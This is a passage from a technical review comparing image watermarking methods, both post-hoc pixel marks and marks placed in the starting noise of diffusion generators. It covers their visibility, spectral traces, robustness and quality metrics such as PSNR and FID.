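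| CIN | Faint, fine dots | 44.3 dB, JND score 1.93 |
| MaskWM | Almost nothing | Among the lowest PSNRs |
| WAM | Almost nothing | 41.4 dB, JND score 0.95 |
| Pixel Seal | Almost nothing | 48.9 dB, JND score 0.34 |
| InvisMark | Almost nothing | Highest PSNR (46.6 dB in the other tests), JND score 0.26 |

StegaStamp does badly on both pixel and frequency measures, and InvisMark does well on both. No method in this table gets a clean spectrum by giving up a good pixel score. The simplest explanation is watermark strength, since a stronger residual lowers PSNR and also rises further above the image's own spectrum.

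Abud and colleagues suggest that a thinly spread spectrum might give the four quiet methods their better quality scores. WAM and MaskWM count against this, since both have low PSNRs. WAM's strong local changes can have a broad, featureless spectrum, as the random patch did.

Averaging can also hide a trace. Suppose every marked picture contained one cosine at the strength used above, each at a different random frequency. Each picture would have two peaks of 185,000. Over many pictures, the average energy at each frequency would be exactly that of random noise, $512^2$. The averaged plot would show no peaks, even though a program could detect them in most of the individual pictures. This may apply to WAM, whose developers saw regular, repeating patterns in large bright or textured areas. These patterns could produce peaks in pictures with such areas that disappear in an average over COCO.

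The benchmark embeds a new random message in each picture, which blurs any feature whose frequency depends on the message. If a service put the same message in every image, those features would be easier to detect. An almost empty plot is therefore good evidence that a method has no fixed grid, but weak evidence that its marks are undetectable.

### How far robustness drives the conflict

Some methods have both kinds of distortion and little robustness. Abud and colleagues found that DWT SVM's decoder does little better than guessing after most attacks stronger than mild JPEG compression. Its lattice and poor LPIPS are therefore not the result of a tradeoff with robustness, and a better design could reduce both. The grids that upsampling layers leave are also avoidable, because smoothing inside the embedder can suppress them without making the decoder fail.

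StegaStamp and DCT CAISS leave traces, but they also gain some robustness. StegaStamp is one of the two most robust post-hoc methods in the benchmark. DCT CAISS resists WMForger, an attack that optimises the picture to remove its mark. WMForger reduced nearly every other decoder to chance accuracy, but DCT CAISS got only about 35% of bits wrong, even after much heavier damage to the picture. DCT CAISS can also be read almost perfectly until blur reaches a certain width, and then it fails abruptly. Abud and colleagues attribute this to energy concentrated in one band, which also produces a shape in the averaged spectrum.

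InvisMark's pixel scores and spectrum are both excellent, but its share of wrong bits climbs unusually steeply under light JPEG compression. Still, low visibility does not always come with poor robustness. When Souček and colleagues combined cropping, compression and brightness changes on images of 1280 by 1280 pixels, only InvisMark and Pixel Seal still recovered more than 90% of the bits, and both are among the three least visible methods by JND score.

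Picture size may explain part of the difference. Most methods enlarge a pattern of fixed size, so the same mark sits at lower frequencies in a larger picture. Abud and colleagues measured an average across methods of 20% wrong bits after JPEG compression at quality 50 on pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, and 7% on pictures of about 2040 by 1300. They point out that the decoder shrinks the larger pictures before reading them, which smooths away much of the damage.

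The enlargement also affects what viewers see. A pattern of 256 by 256 values has at most 128 cycles across. On a screen with 77 pixels per degree, where each image pixel fills one screen pixel, the pattern's finest detail is at 33 cycles per degree when the picture is 299 pixels wide, but at about 5 when it is 2040 pixels wide. The eye is close to its most sensitive at 5 cycles per degree. Enlarging the pattern to fit a larger picture therefore makes the mark more robust but also easier to see, unless the developer makes it fainter.

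Abud and colleagues conclude that robustness and invisibility are "not inherently in tension" in carefully designed methods, because the methods with fewer wrong bits also tend to have better quality scores. This comparison between methods shows that better training can improve both, but within a single design the two still conflict. In Souček and colleagues' tests, TrustMark-P recovered 89% of the bits after brightness changes and similar edits, compared with 97% for TrustMark-Q, a much more visible version of the same watermark.

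*SpreadMark* (2026), a modern descendant of Cox and colleagues' approach, shows the same trade-off over a wider range. Robustness fell as the mark was made fainter, with PSNR ranging from 24 to 38 dB, a fivefold difference in the size of the residual. The paper settles on 30 dB and attributes the method's weakness against deliberate removal to that choice. It describes the choice as a bias towards imperceptibility, although 30 dB means an RMS error of eight grey levels, four times the error at 42 dB.

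A stronger watermark didn't guarantee better detection, even after attacks that redraw the picture with an image generator. SpreadMark's detection score after these attacks was 0.77. The rival methods, which SpreadMark's developers had retrained, scored 0.22 to 0.61 at 24 dB, with residuals twice as strong as SpreadMark's. The developers don't attribute this advantage to spreading, because their experiments don't separate its effect from that of the rest of the training.

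Robustness therefore accounts for most of the conflict that good design can't remove. A faint, noise-like residual scores well on both pixel and frequency measures, but compression can wipe it out. The mark can be protected by making it stronger, which worsens both measures, or by moving it to coarser detail, which mainly harms what viewers see. The size of the remaining conflict is uncertain because none of these studies held the share of bits recovered after compression fixed while moving the mark's energy between frequency bands, then tested the results with both viewers and presence detectors.

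## Watermarks placed in the starting noise of an image generator

An initial-noise watermark sets some of the random numbers from which a diffusion model generates a picture, so no unmarked version of that picture exists. Running the same prompt from the unaltered numbers produces a different picture, often with another layout. A PSNR between the two would measure how much their compositions differ, not whether the watermark is visible.

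*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) describes its method as the first truly invisible watermark because the method does not modify a finished image. Developers of such methods usually report FID, which compares two sets of images, instead of PSNR.

FID can miss a loss of variety. For a single feature, its formula reduces to

$$(m-m_w)^2+(\sigma-\sigma_w)^2$$

where $m$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation in each set. Suppose that 90% of a feature's variance comes from the prompts and 10% from the starting noise, and that a watermark halves the noise's share. Pictures made from the same prompt become much more alike, but the total variance falls by only 5% and $\sigma$ by 2.5%. With $\sigma=1$, FID rises by 0.0006. A user who asks for four versions of one picture might notice the sameness, but FID would hardly change.

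### How Tree-Ring works

Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, works on a latent array of 64 by 64 values in four channels to make a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. A decoder network then turns the finished array into pixels. Tree-Ring takes the Fourier transform of one channel of the starting noise and overwrites the coefficients in a disc $M$ around zero frequency with a key $k$. It then transforms the channel back, and generation proceeds as usual.

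To check a picture, the owner runs the generator's steps in reverse, a procedure called DDIM inversion, and recovers an estimate $\hat z_T$ of the starting noise. The detector measures the average distance from the key:

$$d=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\left|k_i-\mathcal F(\hat z_T)_i\right|$$

A small distance means that the picture carries the mark.

Wen and colleagues tried three keys. They measured FID against real photographs, and Stable Diffusion's unmarked output scored 25.29. They also measured AUC over unedited images and six kinds of edit.

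| Key | FID | Average AUC | AUC after a 75° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 26.56 | 0.963 | 0.994 |
| Random Gaussian values | 25.47 | 0.918 | 0.486 |
| Rings, one Gaussian value per ring | 25.93 | 0.975 | 0.935 |

The random key most resembles ordinary noise and raises FID least, but its detector does no better than guessing after a rotation. The key of zeros survives rotation best but differs most from ordinary noise. The key of rings is a compromise between the two. A larger disc also makes the mark more robust and the pictures worse, so robustness and image quality trade off here too, even though there is no pixel residual.

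### Latent frequencies and image frequencies

Tree-Ring puts its rings in the latent spectrum, not the picture's. Each latent value corresponds to a block of 8 by 8 pixels, so if the decoder only enlarged the array, the finest latent wave would repeat every 16 pixels and the latent spectrum would reach no higher than one sixteenth of a cycle per pixel. But the generator does much more than enlarge, and Wen and colleagues describe the mark's effect as small changes in the layout of the scene.

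Watermarks in latent noise may not need to avoid high frequencies, although the usual advice is to do so because compression would erase them there. Lee and Cho (2025) tested this in *Semantic Watermarking Reinvented* with HSQR, a method that spreads a QR code over nearly the whole latent spectrum. After JPEG compression at quality 25, their detector still picked the right key out of 2,048 for 99.4% of images.

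Strong patterns in the starting noise can show in the picture. RingID, a successor to Tree-Ring, uses rings with much more energy than ordinary noise so that software can tell more keys apart. Lee and Cho found visible ring-like artifacts in its pictures. These may appear because a spectrum that is constant around each circle corresponds to concentric ripples in the noise array.

### Why the spectrum has to be symmetric

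The generator needs real numbers as its starting noise. The Fourier transform of a real array of $M$ by $N$ values satisfies

$$F[M-k,\,N-l]=\overline{F[k,l]}$$

because moving to the mirror frequency flips the sign of every exponent in the Fourier sum. With real values, this only replaces the result with its complex conjugate. The property is called conjugate or Hermitian symmetry.

Suppose a program adds $\delta$ to the coefficient at $(k,l)$ and leaves its mirror alone. The inverse transform then adds

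$$\frac{\delta}{MN}\,e^{i\theta},\qquad \theta=2\pi\left(\frac{km}{M}+\frac{ln}{N}\right)$$

at position $(m,n)$, which is a complex number. If the program drops the imaginary part, it keeps half the sum of this number and its conjugate:

$$\frac{1}{MN}\left(\frac{\delta}{2}\,e^{i\theta}+\frac{\bar\delta}{2}\,e^{-i\theta}\right)$$

The chosen coefficient has changed by only $\delta/2$, half the intended amount, and its mirror coefficient, which should not have changed, has changed by $\bar\delta/2$. The total energy of the change is $2\times|\delta/2|^2 = |\delta|^2/2$, half the intended $|\delta|^2$.

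Each of Tree-Ring's rings has the same value, say $a+bi$, at both mirror positions. Dropping the imaginary part of the noise averages that value with its conjugate and leaves only $a$, so the imaginary half of the key is lost. Lee and Cho found this half almost empty. When they ignored it during detection, the share of images matched to the right key rose from 11.4% to 41.6%.

The loss also makes the noise too weak. A disc of radius 14 contains 613 of the channel's 4,096 coefficients, or 15%. If they lose half their energy, the variance of the channel falls by 7.5% and its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.962. Lee and Cho also measured 0.962 for Tree-Ring over 1,000 samples. The scale matters because the generator was trained only on noise with a standard deviation of 1. In *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), halving the standard deviation ruined the images, but that experiment doesn't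 show how much harm a far smaller shortfall of 4% does.

### Methods that keep the symmetry

Lee and Cho designed two methods that preserve the symmetry. HSTR uses Tree-Ring's pattern with a symmetric key. HSQR writes the QR code into the signs of the coefficients' real and imaginary parts and leaves their sizes unchanged, so the noise stays close to Gaussian. Both methods embed the mark in the central 44 by 44 values of the latent array, which protects it against cropping.

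Lee and Cho compared these methods with others in a case study in *Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking* (October 2026). Verification is the share of marked pictures detected at a false-alarm rate of 1%, averaged over unedited pictures and nine attacks. The change in FID is relative to unmarked output from the same generator, on 1,000 pictures. RivaGAN is a neural post-hoc method.

| Method | Verification | Change in FID |
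|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 0.699 | +1.184 |
| HSTR | 0.993 | −0.099 |
| RingID | 0.999 | +2.054 |
| HSQR | 0.999 | −0.721 |
| RivaGAN | 0.692 | −0.785 |

Lee and Cho warn that comparing HSTR with Tree-Ring doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry, because HSTR also moves the mark to the centre. The supplement to their 2025 paper separates the two changes. Adding symmetry alone raised the share of correctly matched pictures from 0.114 to 0.777 and lowered FID from 26.42 to 25.07. Moving the mark to the centre as well raised the share to 0.889 but left FID almost unchanged at 25.06, so nearly all the improvement in FID for the ring pattern came from symmetry.

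The contrast between HSQR and RingID is weaker evidence because RingID's rings are also much stronger than normal noise, which alone could explain its worse FID.

The negative values also need care, because RivaGAN changes the pixels of every picture and still has the best FID in the table. These changes are unlikely to have improved the pictures, so an FID difference of less than about one point is poor evidence of how visible a watermark is.

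### Writing the pattern in space or in frequency

Two studies from 2024 compared writing the pattern directly into the latent array with writing it into the array's Fourier transform.

*Attack-Resilient Image Watermarking Using Stable Diffusion* (Zhang, Bearfield and colleagues, 2024) presents ZoDiac, which puts a Tree-Ring pattern into an existing picture. ZoDiac estimates the starting noise that would produce the picture and adds the rings to that noise. It then adjusts the noise until the generator reproduces the picture closely, and blends in some of the original until SSIM reaches 0.92. PSNR can be used again here because there is an original to compare with the watermarked picture.

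The Fourier version had a PSNR of 29.41 dB and the spatial version 26.47 dB, or RMS errors of about 9 and 12 grey levels. The spatial version also left distortion in the centre of the picture that was visible to the naked eye. SSIM was equal because the blending held it at a set value, but LPIPS was 0.09 for both and so did not reflect the visible difference. The spatial mark survived a 90° rotation far better, however, with a detection rate of 0.998 against 0.538.

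Ma, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *PiGW*, trained a network to write the watermark into the starting noise. After ten rounds of training, FID was 73.21 when the network embedded the watermark in the spatial domain and 31.57 when it embedded it in the frequency domain. Only the frequency version used a learned mask that favoured some frequencies over others, so the gap reflects both the mask and the change of domain.

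Another PiGW experiment suggests that the domain is not the main cause. PiGW's training normally penalises noise that departs from a Gaussian distribution, and removing this penalty worsened FID from 24.76 to 76.2. Frequency embedding apparently does little for quality unless the noise also stays close to Gaussian.

### Gaussian Shading and the loss of variety

Gaussian Shading works in the spatial domain and preserves those statistics exactly, at least for a single image. In its basic version, the key fixes the sign of every value in the latent array, and the generator draws only the magnitudes at random. If the key is random, each value still follows a standard normal distribution. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarks for AI-generated content, notes that the method's proof of "lossless performance" covers the distribution of a single image.

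Across many pictures with one key, the signs never change. Take two starting arrays $z$ and $z'$ that share a key. The product of two values in the same position is always positive, and its average is

$$\mathbb E\,[z_iz_i']=\big(\mathbb E|z_i|\big)^2=\frac{2}{\pi}\approx0.64$$

All the pictures start from noise with a correlation of 0.64, compared with an average of 0 for independent noise, so one would expect them to look more alike.

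*Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) measured how watermarks affect the variety of pictures generated from the same prompt, using 60 pictures for each of 60 prompts. Variety fell by 9.1% with Gaussian Shading and by 13.2% with SEAL, another initial-noise method. It didn't change with Tree-Ring, although *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* reports that Tree-Ring also reduces variability.

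Gaussian Shading looks good or bad by FID depending on the reference set. Against real photographs, Lee and Cho measured 24.78 in their 2025 paper, slightly better than HSQR and well ahead of Tree-Ring. Against unmarked images from the same generator, the November 2026 study measured 5.42, compared with 4.64 between two unmarked sets. The results can differ because a set of images can move away from unmarked output without moving further from real photographs. Unmarked output is the better reference, since the watermark is meant to leave that output unchanged.

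### PhaseMark and the return of PSNR

*PhaseMark* (Lee and Cho, January 2026) watermarks the latent spectrum of a finished picture and leaves the starting noise unchanged. It encodes the picture into a latent array, applies a Fourier transform to the central part of each channel, and writes 128 bits by changing the phases of mid-frequency coefficients. It then restores the spectrum's symmetry and decodes the array back into pixels.

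The four variants score between 31.7 and 34.2 dB PSNR. Encoding and decoding a picture with no watermark already limits PSNR to 36.4 dB. If the error from this round trip is unrelated to the error from the watermark, the round trip accounts for about 59% of the squared error in the faintest variant.

PhaseMark is useful for judging the scores because both FID and PSNR apply to it. Its strongest variant raises FID by only 0.042, but its PSNR of 31.7 dB means an RMS error of 6.6 grey levels, more than three times the error at 42 dB. A watermark can therefore have a good FID and still change every picture by a large amount.

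PhaseMark also provides a cleaner test of symmetry, because Lee and Cho switched it on and off within one variant. Enforcing symmetry raised the share of pictures traced to the right user from 0.694 to 0.980 and lowered PSNR from 34.01 to 32.44 dB. They explain that PSNR was higher without symmetry only because part of the watermark was missing. In the starting-noise methods, symmetry improved both detection and FID. A symmetric mark brings the starting noise closer to a normal distribution, but it adds error to an existing picture.

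### Whether the conflict disappears

Placing the watermark in the starting noise removes the conflict between pixel error and spectral trace described in earlier sections, because there is no residual and the developer doesn't have to decide where in the spectrum to put its energy. A related conflict remains, since the pattern must be regular enough to detect while the noise still looks ordinary over many pictures.

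A watermark that can't be seen in any single picture can still show up when the pixels of many pictures are averaged. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) describes an attack that subtracts the average of many unmarked pictures from the average of many marked ones. The result approximates what the watermark adds, and an attacker can use it to forge the mark. The estimate improves with more marked pictures, and the two sets don't need to show the same scenes. The presence detector WMD also found Tree-Ring watermarks without the key.

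Some of this loss of variety is avoidable. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* chooses new signs for the starting noise of every picture, using an error-correcting code that looks random to anyone without the key. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* kept variety within 1.3% of that of unmarked output, even with one key for all pictures.

Watermarks in the starting noise can come close to satisfying the strictest definition of invisibility, but only a generator's operator can use them, and only on pictures the generator makes. Detection by inversion takes about four seconds per picture, compared with 0.05 seconds for PhaseMark. Marking a photograph or other existing picture still requires changing its pixels, and the change can be large when the mark goes through the generator's noise, as with ZoDiac (29 dB).
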